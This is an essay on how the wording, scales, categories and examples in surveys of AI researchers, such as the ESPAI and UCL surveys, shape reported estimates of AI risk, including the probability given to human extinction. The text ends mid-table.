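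Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, defends it in the AI Impacts FAQ and also criticises the UCL survey's first published results, in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). She objects that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for the ESPAI in 2023, and that the UCL team excluded about 20% of the completed surveys, wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite, and reported no effort to reduce or measure bias in who replied.

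The comparison of response rates isn't quite fair. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) ended up in the analysis. The ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. Roughly 15% of those invited started the ESPAI and 14% reached the end, compared with 7.6% and 5.3% for the UCL survey. The ESPAI still had a much higher response rate, perhaps partly because it paid people $50 and the UCL team paid nothing.

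The 2026 UCL paper answers the complaint about transparency fairly well. The team collected 43,325 papers posted since 2020 in four AI-related categories on the preprint site arXiv, found 165,226 authors, and invited a random selection of them. This group is broader than the ESPAI's and includes social scientists who study AI and people who use it in other sciences. The team excluded surveys whose respondents had not clicked "yes" on a consent form, which seems unlikely to have much to do with their opinions about extinction.

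The difference between the questions explains the gap between the two surveys much better than a low response rate does. If 10% of invited researchers would name existential risk, people with this worry would have to be only about a third as likely to take part as everyone else for the share among respondents to fall to 3.4%. That is hard to believe, especially as AI Impacts expects people who work on AI safety to be more willing than others to answer such surveys.

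O'Donovan and colleagues are partly right about the main objection. AI Impacts itself accepts that researchers' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody knows exactly what participants imagine when they give a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. It also accepts that AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. An open question is a good way to find out what those other concerns are.

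But the criticism that probabilities hide uncertainty and diversity of opinion is weak. A researcher who gives 20% to each of the five outcomes in the value question is telling us they are very uncertain. If the same person answers "misinformation" to the UCL question, we learn what they are thinking about but not how sure they are. Headlines that report medians do hide how much researchers disagree, but so would a headline saying that only 3% of researchers worry most about extinction.

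Karanam's article answers the question in its title with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The open question can't support that answer, because it measured only how many people put existential risk first. Someone who thought about extinction every day but worried slightly more about war would count as unconcerned.

### Weighing benefits against risks

The UCL team also asked about the balance of AI's benefits and risks, and reports that 87% of researchers believe the benefits outweigh or equal the risks. According to Tech Brew, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks. Combining the last two groups instead of the first two would give 42% who think the risks equal or outweigh the benefits, which is just as accurate but sounds much gloomier.

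The middle group could also include people with very different views. One researcher may expect AI to do little good and little harm, while another may expect it to cure diseases and put millions out of work. Both would say that the benefits and risks are about equal.

Separate ratings of benefits and risks make it possible to distinguish these people. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI scientists in the United States to rate how likely five benefits and five risks were, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The benefits included better health and a stronger economy, and the risks included job losses and giving some people too much power. Bao then used a statistical method to group scientists with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, which Bao calls ambivalent, included 41% of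 the scientists and thought both the benefits and the risks likely. Only 6% were in a group that gave both low to medium ratings.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a later version of this study in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report its main results, from 2,352 scientists and a separate survey of the public. Again 40.9% of the scientists were ambivalent, compared with 21.2% of the public. The sizes of the other groups changed a lot between the two versions. Sceptics, who expect high risks and low benefits, made up 21% of the scientists in the dissertation and 9.5% in the article, while the group with middling views on both risks and benefits went from 9% to 28.8%. The size of the ambivalent group therefore seems fairly robust, but it would be unwise to quote the share of sceptics without saying how the analysis defined them.

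The ratings show that many AI scientists expect both large benefits and serious social problems. Extinction was not among the ten items, so we can't tell from the ratings whether these scientists also fear a catastrophe.

### Agreeing with a statement

Another common format presents a statement and asks whether people agree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got answers from 111, who rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of these, 77% agreed with the statement "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78%). But someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand could easily agree, just as most people would say that engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing.

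Another statement was "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and 43% agreed with it. The two shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. They may consistently think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and that researchers should still take it seriously. But a journalist could give very different impressions of experts' views depending on which statement they reported.

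Some of the overlap may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than looking for reasons to disagree. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) by giving opposite statements about crime to randomly chosen groups of Americans. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 57% of the other agreed that social conditions are more to blame. These shares add up to 117%. If people had answered by their beliefs alone, the total would be no more than 100%, allowing for sampling error, because no one could agree with both statements.

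Acquiescence tends to be weaker among people with more education, so it may affect AI researchers less. Field's respondents didn't agree with everything, since only 17% accepted that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Even if acquiescence added 17 points to the 77%, 60% would still agree. Acquiescence matters more for statements that divide opinion evenly. For example, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and a few points of acquiescence could have produced that majority. Giving half of the respondents the opposite statement would show how large the effect is.

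The wording of a statement can also make it unclear what agreement means. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. They report answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. One statement was that it is "plausible" that an AI system's decisions "could" lead, before the century is over, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

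These 36% of researchers agreed that it is "plausible" that AI "could" cause such a catastrophe, which doesn't mean they expect it to. Two people who both put the chance at 2% might disagree about whether that makes it plausible, in which case only one of them would be counted in the 36%. The result can't be turned into a probability without knowing how likely each person thinks something must be to count as plausible.

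Some respondents also said they would have agreed if the statement had mentioned something less extreme than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many are seriously concerned about the harm AI might do. Others objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions", because people decide how to build and use it. They could disagree with the statement while fearing the catastrophe it describes. Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as something between a belief and a signal of which side a person is on.

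The scale had no neutral option, to make respondents decide which way they leaned. This makes the results hard to compare with surveys that offer one. When the UCL team asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. If we leave out the neutral answers, agreement rises to 68%, but we can't know how the neutral respondents would have answered if forced to choose.

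### When the interviewer names the risk

Interviews let people explain their answers, but the interviewer still chooses what to ask about. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Hardly anyone in the UCL survey seems to have named this risk, which had no code of its own.

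Part of the difference may be real, because AI changed a lot in the year between the two studies. The UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But the interviews would probably have produced a high number anyway because of how participants were recruited. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed. Seven of them were found through literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on AI models that improve themselves. The other ten were found through personal contacts and recommendations.

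The interviewer then spent much of each conversation on how AI might automate AI research, before asking what risks this could bring and how worried the participant was about them compared with other AI risks. By then the subject was fresh in participants' minds. Field and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude, sort participants by how much priority they gave this risk, but didn't measure whether two coders would agree. They make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

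The interviews are more useful for explaining the worry than for estimating how common it is. In 18 of the 25 transcripts, participants described automated research as a risk that makes other risks worse, because it speeds up everything else AI can do. A researcher with this view might answer the UCL question with "misuse" or "jobs" and still think automated research is what makes those problems urgent.

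## Labelling the ends of the scale and dividing it up

The labels on a response scale can influence answers, just as an interviewer can by naming a risk. A 7 out of 10 means little until we know what 0 and 10 stand for. A contented person might choose 6 if 10 is the best life anyone has ever had, but 9 if 10 is a life without serious complaints. The number of categories also matters, especially when people have to divide probability among them.

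### Numbers beside the labels

The numbers printed on a scale can change what its labels mean to respondents. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report an experiment from July 1988 in which interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Respondents chose a rung on a picture of a ladder, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The eleven rungs ran from 0 to 10 for one randomly chosen group and from −5 to 5 for the other. On the 0-to-10 ladder, 34% of people put themselves on the middle rung or lower, compared with 13% on the other ladder. If we count both ladders from 0 to 10, the average answer was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

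Respondents are likely to read "not at all successful" as having had no particular success if the bottom of the scale is numbered 0, but as outright failure if it is numbered −5. Someone who has done all right without achieving anything special might choose 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but would be unlikely to choose −2, the equivalent point, on a scale from −5 to 5.

People might also dislike giving themselves a negative score. To check this, Schwarz and colleagues gave 101 students an anonymous questionnaire in which half rated their own success in life and half rated their parents'. The −5 to 5 scale raised the average from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students themselves and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents. The effect was not reliably larger for the students' own lives, as it should have been if pride were the main cause. In a third experiment, 22 students read how a man had rated his satisfaction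 with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits on average if he had chosen −4, and 1.0 if he had chosen the same position on the 0-to-10 scale, where it was numbered 1. The sample was very small, but the result supports the idea that the numbers change what an answer means.

The effect doesn't depend on respondents seeing the scale. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz et al., 1994) found that politicians got better ratings on a −5 to 5 scale than on a 0 to 10 scale, both by mail and by telephone.

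The 1991 paper recommends starting at 0 when a question is about how much there is of one thing, and using negative and positive numbers when it is about two opposites. By this rule, numbers from −2 to 2 would suit the ESPAI's value question better than numbers from 1 to 5. But they would also suggest equal steps between the categories, which makes little sense for extinction. AI Impacts has published the labels without numbers, and if respondents saw them in that form, they had only the words to guide them. Each of the five categories also has its own label, so the meaning of the middle ones depends less on the end labels than it did on the German ladder.

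Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts (2022) did put numbers beside words, defining a "small chance" as 10% and a "high chance" as 90%. This makes vague words precise, but the same word can have different numbers in different questions. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, "unlikely" meant 21–40% in a question about whether AI could make technological progress explode, and 10–40% in one about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions. A researcher who gave both a 15% chance would have had to answer "quite unlikely" to the first and "unlikely" to the second. Anyone who compared only the words would think the researcher considered the first less likely.

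### Stronger words and wider ranges

The words at the ends of the scale also affect answers. In 1990, Pollack, Friedman and Presby found that a scale from "terrible" to "superior" gives different results from one from "very bad" to "very good". People seem reluctant to choose extreme words. Albert Wildt and Michael Mazis, in *Determinants of Scale Responses* (1978), found that a label's wording and its position on the scale both affect answers.

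If AI Impacts had written "very bad" instead of "extremely bad", respondents would probably have given the category a higher probability. More futures would qualify as very bad, and respondents might be less reluctant to use the milder label. But these experiments collected ratings rather than probabilities, and someone who avoids calling a product "terrible" may still readily give a terrible future a 10% chance.

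The psychologist Allen Parducci explained how the ends of a scale affect the points in between with his range-frequency theory, which he set out in *Category Judgment* (1965). According to the theory, a rating is a compromise between two ways of placing an item among the others that a person has in mind:

rating = a × range value + (1 − a) × frequency value

The range value is how far the item lies from the lowest item (0) to the highest (1). The frequency value is the item's rank, also scaled from 0 to 1, and comes from people's tendency to use all parts of a scale about equally often. The weight a is often about a half.

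Suppose someone rates five possible harms from AI and privately puts their severity at 0, 5, 10, 30 and 100, where 100 is human extinction. The harm with a severity of 30 has a range value of 0.30. It is worse than three of the other four, so its frequency value is 0.75. Weighting the two values equally gives it a rating of 0.525, just above the middle of the scale. This rating can change even if the person's opinion of the harm doesn't. If we take extinction off the list, the same harm becomes the worst one and its rating rises to 1. If we keep extinction but replace the harms at 5 and 10 with harms at 60 and 80, it is worse than only one of the others, and its rating drops to 0.275.

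In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), Parducci asked students to rate how wrong various acts were. Students judged the same acts more harshly in a list of mostly minor offences than in a list of mostly serious ones. *The Category Effect with Rating Scales* (1986), by Parducci and Douglas Wedell, found that the mix of items matters less when the scale has more categories.

The theory applies most directly to the ESPAI's concern ratings, which allowed only four answers. A longer list of catastrophes might have made deepfakes seem less concerning. In the value question, people give probabilities instead of ratings, so the theory can only apply to how they sort possible futures into categories. Someone who thinks of extinction as the end of the range may put a long dictatorship under "on balance bad", while someone who isn't thinking about extinction may call it "extremely bad".

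The range of a scale can also affect numerical forecasts. People often assume that the average person's answer lies near the middle of the options, as Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Response Scales as Frames of Reference*, explain. For *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) collected predictions of the results of three field experiments in development economics. They randomly varied four features of the form:

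- whether an example before the questions used a small or a large effect (0.1 or 0.3 standard deviations)
- whether people answered in standard deviations or in the study's own units
- whether they typed a number or moved a slider
- whether the slider covered a narrow or a wide range

The forecasts were generally robust to these changes, except that a wider slider range went with higher forecasts, both among people who gave low numbers and among those who gave high ones. So a sensible person can be unaffected by most features of a form and still be influenced by where the scale ends. There is less room for this effect in the value question than in a forecast with no natural limit, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 100%.

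### How categories attract probability

When people divide probability among categories, they tend to spread it too evenly. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found an early sign of this in 1978, when they asked people, including car mechanics, how likely various faults were to be the reason a car won't start. One version of the list left out some of the causes, so they belonged under "all other causes". The probability of that category should have risen by as much as the missing causes had received on the full list, but it rose by less, and the remaining named causes took up the rest.

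One explanation is that people forget about causes that aren't on the list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. They think people typically start from an even split over the categories they see and then adjust it too little. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe an experiment that separates the two explanations. Participants estimated how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would be the next to top a magazine's ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford inside this single option didn't raise its probability, but giving each of these schools its own line raised the total, even though both versions reminded people of the same schools.

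Fox and Clemen also tested members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose job is to help other people make judgements like these. They asked how many members the society would have in five years. Half saw one category for "more than 1,000" and four for smaller numbers, and the other half saw one for "1,000 or less" and four for larger numbers. The median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12% when that range was a single category and 27% when it was split into four.

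In a similar task, MBA students gave the probability that the Jakarta stock index and the NASDAQ would each end the year at 4,000 or below. One version of the question covered that range with one of its four categories, and the other split it across three. The students' median knowledge rating was 0 out of 10 for the Jakarta index and 7 for the NASDAQ.

| Forecast | Fewer categories | More categories | What an even split would give |
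|---|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 20% and 80% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 25% and 75% |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% and 75% |

For the Jakarta index, the median student split the probability evenly. Knowledge of the NASDAQ only halved the difference between the versions.

Sometimes the wording alone suggests the categories. University of Chicago students gave a median of 30% when asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. The median was 15%, close to one in seven, when they were asked how likely the week's highest temperature was to occur on Sunday. The first wording makes people think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second makes them think of seven days.

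This version of the effect is weaker than it first seemed. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans and found support for the effect in four of six tests. The medians for a question like the one about Sunday were 24% and 15%. In one of the two tests that didn't support the effect, people chose between a safe payment and a bet. In the original study, 23% chose the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the shares were 21% and 24%. However, the value question has boxes, and changing the wording of a sentence is a more subtle manipulation than changing the boxes on a form.

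### How large the effect could be

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, turned the tendency towards an even split into a simple formula. In its simplest version, the probability that someone states is a weighted average of an even split and what they believe:

stated probability = w × (1 ÷ number of categories) + (1 − w) × belief

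Suppose a person believes that an outcome has a 1% chance, and the even split has a weight of 20%. With five categories, they state

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 1% = 4.8%

With a yes-or-no question, where the even split is 50%, they state

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1% = 10.8%

The 20% weight is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the weight for AI researchers, but it is not an absurd choice. The formula gives the decision analysts a weight of 25% and a belief of about 9% when applied to their answers in the table above. The weight is 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for the Jakarta index.

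However, other formulas also describe partition dependence, and they differ most for small probabilities. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) models people as wanting to report something close to what they believe while staying noncommittal. In this model, they therefore raise each belief to a power below 1 and then rescale the numbers to add up to 100%. The table compares this with the weighted average, using a power of 0.8 to match the 20% weight and assuming that the person thinks the other categories are equally likely.

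| Belief | Format | Weighted average | Power formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Five categories | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 1% | Yes or no | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | Five categories | 4.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | Yes or no | 10.0% | 0.06% |

With the weighted average, someone who thinks an outcome has a one in ten thousand chance states almost the same probability as someone who thinks it is impossible. With the power formula, the first person's answer is about five or six times too high but still tiny. Both formulas predict a higher answer to a yes-or-no question, which fits the higher averages on the ESPAI's direct extinction questions, though those questions also differ in other ways.

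The ESPAI results show that the weighted average can't be right with a 20% weight for everyone. Nobody with that weight would put less than 4% on any of the five categories, but 42% of participants put less than 5% on "extremely bad", and few of them are likely to have chosen a number between 4 and 5. An answer of 1% implies a weight of at most 5%, and an answer of 0 implies a weight of zero. Either many researchers are hardly affected, or the effect shrinks for very small probabilities, as in the power formula. Suleymanov also finds that the strength of the effect seems to depend on the categories, so a correction that works for one version of a question may not work for another.

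### Does expertise help?

Expertise reduces partition dependence but doesn't reliably remove it. Suleymanov lists studies that found it among professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors and options traders. The traders are especially relevant because AI researchers also have a lot of mathematical training. The traders made consistent choices when they knew the odds, but still showed partition dependence when they had to judge the odds themselves.

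Knowledge that distinguishes one outcome from another seems to help. In an experiment by Kelly See, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, people watched coloured shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each kind had appeared. Those who had seen the shapes more often and for longer were less drawn to an even split, though the bias didn't disappear. AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but none of them has seen how even one world with HLMI turns out.

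The ESPAI offers only weak clues. Participants with at least twenty years in their field were less likely than others to put 5% or more on "extremely bad", as we would expect if long experience reduced the pull towards 20%. But those with over 1,000 citations were no less likely to. According to Grace and colleagues, participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. If thinking about the subject only weakened the pull, those whose real estimates were below 20% should have given lower numbers. Worried people probably think about AI risk more, which would hide any reduction in the bias.

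Careful design doesn't solve the problem either. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied experts who gave probabilities online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. The experts' answers were also drawn towards their earlier answers, and the size of the biases could depend on the order of the questions and whether they were on the same page. The ESPAI is an online survey too, so no interviewer could check whether a participant who answered 5% meant it.

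### The five categories of the value question

In the value question, an even split puts 40% on good outcomes and 40% on bad ones, which makes a group of optimists look less optimistic. Suppose the average answers in 2023 include a 20% weight on the even split. Without it, the average for good outcomes would rise from 52% to 55%, and the average for bad ones would fall from 27% to 24%. These changes are small, but the average for "extremely bad" would fall by nearly a third, from 9% to about 6%, because it was furthest from the 20% that an even split gives each outcome.

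This matters a lot to anyone who gives extinction a heavy weight. With a weight of −20 for the worst category, the average score was −1.23. Removing the even split would raise it to −0.64, about half as far below zero.

The meaning of the labels could matter even more. "On balance" means that the bad outweighs the good, while "extremely" describes how bad the result is. An extremely bad future is also bad on balance, so the categories overlap if read literally. Bad futures also range from slightly more harm than good to the end of humanity. A researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dictatorship that lasts for centuries could put either 2% or 12% on "extremely bad", depending on whether they include the dictatorship. That ten-point difference is larger than any that partition dependence produced in the example above.

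Adding "very bad" between the two bad categories would make it clearer where the dictatorship belongs. But with three bad categories and two good ones, the even split would lean towards pessimism, with 50% on bad outcomes and 33% on good ones. Adding "very good" as well would restore the balance, but people would then have to fill in seven numbers.

There is also no category for mixed futures, such as one in which AI cures most diseases but destroys democracy. As with the UCL question about benefits and risks, people who expect a lot of both could end up in the middle with those who expect little of either. They might instead put half the probability at each end, even though they don't expect either extreme. Bao found a large group of ambivalent scientists, which suggests that such views are common.

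A "mixed" category would separate these people from those who expect little to happen. Respondents would also give it some probability just because it was listed. With six categories and a 20% weight on the even split, someone who thinks a mixed future is impossible would still give it 3.3%. Separate ratings like Bao's would avoid this problem, but they wouldn't show which futures contain both good and bad outcomes.

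### What a test would have to show

AI Impacts could test how much these choices matter by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the value question. A new label can change both how people divide up probability and what they think the options mean, so a difference in answers wouldn't be enough on its own.

The clearest way to test for partition dependence is to keep the bad categories the same and change the others. One group could see the usual five categories, and another could see the two bad ones plus a single category for "neutral or good". "Extremely bad" means the same in both versions, so the average probability given to it should stay the same if people state what they believe. With a 20% weight on the even split, that average would be 2.7 points higher in the three-category version. But having two bad categories out of three might also raise the average by suggesting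 that the surveyors expect bad outcomes. Another group could see three detailed good categories instead of two. With the same weight, this would lower the average for "extremely bad" by only 0.7 points, which would be hard to detect even with 2,700 participants.

A yes-or-no version would have a larger effect. If it asked for the probability that the long-run impact will be "extremely bad", with the same example in brackets, a 20% weight would raise the average from 9% to 15%. If the average stayed at 9%, there would be little reason to worry about the number of categories.

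To test the labels, AI Impacts could add "very bad" to one group's form. Partition dependence alone, with a 20% weight on an even split across the categories, would lower the average for "extremely bad" by less than a percentage point. A fall from 9% to 5% would suggest that many people had been using "extremely bad" for disasters well short of extinction. If the average stayed near 9%, they had probably been reserving the label for the very worst outcomes.

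It would also help to describe a few futures, such as the long dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people, and ask participants which category each belongs in. These questions should come after the value question, so that the descriptions don't influence answers to it. Changing "extremely bad" to "very bad" for half of the participants would show whether the word changes where people put these futures. If the milder word raised the probability given to the worst category but both groups sorted the futures in the same way, reluctance to use extreme words would explain the increase better than a change in the category's meaning.

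## Adding an example such as "human extinction"

Changing "extremely bad" to "very bad" would leave the example in brackets, "e.g. human extinction", and that example may have more effect than the adverb on which futures people put in the category. Few people read a questionnaire carefully enough to notice that "e.g." makes extinction one case among several, and that the category therefore covers the same futures with or without the example.

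The researcher described earlier sees a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dictatorship that lasts for centuries. The example may clarify the category by showing that "extremely bad" refers to the fate of humanity rather than a bad decade for the job market. It may narrow the category, so that the researcher counts only extinction and answers 2%. It may set a threshold, so that they count only futures about as bad as extinction and answer 2% or 12%, depending on whether they think the dictatorship is that bad. Or it may bring extinction vividly to mind and raise their estimate of its probability from 2% to perhaps 4%.

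An example such as "human extinction" lowers the answer if it narrows what respondents consider or sets a high threshold, and raises it if it makes the outcome more vivid. So if AI Impacts removed the example and the average stayed at 9%, the example might have no effect, or its effects might cancel out.

Vivid examples can strongly influence how people judge a risk. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Eric Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance against death from terrorism, but only $12.03 for insurance against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. "Human extinction" may be a less vivid example than it looks, because it gives only the end result, while a terrorist attack is easy to picture. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 ESPAI and later regretted it,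 complained to Scientific American that the survey doesn't specify how extinction would happen.

### Experiments on examples

Most experiments on examples concern everyday behaviour. *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* (Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, 2014) reports three studies of questions about food. People reported eating more when the examples were common foods than when they were rare ones. Unusual examples changed the answers more than typical ones, probably because people think of the typical ones anyway. Tourangeau and colleagues conclude that people consider a limited number of items from the category when they answer, and that the examples affect which items they consider and how many.

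Considering more items makes an answer more accurate, but examples can also push other items out of mind. A field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, broadly fits this idea. According to *Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires*, examples help people remember kinds of events that don't easily come to mind, but may reduce recall of kinds that do. In *I Say, They Say*, a telephone survey of 1,761 Americans about multitasking, Aizpurua, Park and colleagues (2021) randomly gave people one of two sets of examples (watching TV or watching kids, or walking or talking with someone else) or no examples. All three groups mentioned about the same number of activities, but people were more likely to mention an activity if it was given as an example, and those without examples more often mentioned other things. If the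 value question works this way, the word "extinction" draws attention away from wars and dictatorships.

Examples can affect opinions too. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022) studied how 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia rated their confidence in social media. For a random half, the question added "like Facebook and Twitter".

| | With examples | Without examples |
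|---|---|---|
| No confidence at all | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Quite a lot or a great deal | 14.3% | 21.0% |
| Considered Snapchat when answering | 30.5% | 37.3% |
| Considered "other" platforms | 19.3% | 26.0% |

The overall effect on confidence was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.102 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). Nearly eight in ten people said they had considered Facebook, whether or not they saw the example, so most didn't need the reminder. The example may have led them to give Facebook more weight or made them less likely to think of Snapchat.

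Aizpurua and colleagues found no effect among people with a university-level education, which suggests that examples wouldn't affect AI researchers much either. But most of the overall effect came from Slovenia, where the fewest people used social media. This may mean that examples matter more when people know less about the subject, and few AI researchers are experts on the long-run effects of AI. In 2023, only 10.3% of ESPAI participants said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

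None of these experiments asked for probabilities, but the business-school experiment described earlier did. Naming four schools inside a single option didn't raise the probability people gave it. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues found that typical examples made no difference, but unusual and unlikely ones made people think the whole category less likely. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, although the two are the same.

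Mentioning extinction could make answers less pessimistic, though critics of the ESPAI tend to assume it makes them more so. A researcher who finds extinction far-fetched might dismiss the whole category because of its example. They might put 1% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" when they would have put 8% on "extremely bad" alone, with wars and dictatorships in mind.

Whether extinction is a typical example probably depends on the person. Only 3.4% of researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their top worry, so it may not be the first bad outcome that many of them think of. But a question about extremely bad results for humanity encourages people to imagine the worst, and extinction is an obvious candidate.

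Grace and colleagues point out that the ESPAI answers for "extremely bad" are close to the answers to the direct extinction questions. They suggest that most of the extremely bad futures respondents imagined therefore involved extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If so, the example either narrowed the category or set a very high threshold for it.

However, the average for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the averages for the direct questions ranged from 14% to 19%, even though extinction can't be more likely than a category that includes it. The direct questions also cover AI that falls short of HLMI, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The format of the questions must have affected the answers substantially, so we can learn little from the similar medians about what people put in the category. AI Impacts also reports that some respondents wrote about risks other than extinction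 in open-ended answers.

### The words in brackets in other surveys

Other surveys have asked nearly the same question with different words beside "extremely bad". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked an early version in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote "existential catastrophe" in brackets, without "e.g.", so the phrase reads as a definition of "extremely bad". Bostrom uses the term for extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which could include a dictatorship that never ends.

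In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used the ESPAI's example in a survey of authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts drew on in 2016 and 2022. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) gives the 2022 labels, which are the same as those from 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked the US public a similar question, but people chose one option instead of giving probabilities.

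| Survey | Date of answers | Who answered | Words beside "extremely bad" | Result for that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | "existential catastrophe" | Mean 18% |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 researchers (whole survey) | "e.g. human extinction" | Median 5% |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018 | 2,000 US adults | "possibly human extinction" | 12% of people chose it |
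| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | 373 researchers | "e.g., human extinction" | Median 2% |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 559 researchers | "e.g. human extinction" | Mean 14%, median 5% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,704 researchers | "e.g. human extinction" | Mean 9%, median 5% |

We can't use this table to measure the effect of the example, because every survey in it mentions extinction or an existential catastrophe. The results are also of different kinds. The 12% is a share of people, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance would probably have chosen a milder option.

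The choice of respondents clearly mattered a lot in Müller and Bostrom's survey. All four groups saw the same words, but their averages ranged from 6% among members of the Greek AI association to 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The 24% figure therefore doesn't show that "existential catastrophe" makes people more pessimistic than "human extinction". The average for the group chosen from the 100 most cited AI authors was 8%, close to the ESPAI's 9% in 2023, but only 29 of them answered, so we shouldn't make much of the similarity.

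The median also varied between surveys that used the same example. It went from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019–20 and back to 5% in 2022, although all three surveys drew respondents from the same two conferences. A three-point difference between surveys with different examples would therefore be weak evidence that the change of example caused it.

Part of the dip might come from the definition of HLMI. Most of Zhang and colleagues' respondents read that machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The ESPAI's older definition has machines doing every task better and more cheaply, which sounds more dangerous. The people Zhang and colleagues recontacted from the 2016 survey saw the ESPAI's definition, and their overall expectations weren't significantly different. But there were at most 84 of them, and the comparison used a single score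 for the whole scale, with equal steps between categories. Such a score can easily hide a change in the worst category. Between the two surveys, it rose only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.59, while the median for "extremely bad" fell by more than half.

### Extinction and flourishing are not opposites

The example at the good end of the scale, "rapid growth in human flourishing", also affects how the results look. Growth in flourishing is a matter of degree, unlike extinction, which is final and either happens or doesn't. The label doesn't specify how fast the growth has to be or how long it has to last, so the past two centuries, in which life expectancy more than doubled, might qualify. A future may therefore count as extremely good if it continues a familiar trend, but as extremely bad only if humanity ends or something comparable happens.

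Suppose a researcher gives these chances to the long-run results of HLMI:

- 5% for an end to disease, poverty and war
- 20% for living standards that grow as fast as in the past two centuries
- 63% for something less dramatic
- 9% for a lasting collapse in living standards
- 3% for human extinction

If the researcher treats each example as the least that qualifies, the answers depend heavily on which pair of examples the survey uses.

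| Example of "extremely good" | Example of "extremely bad" | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
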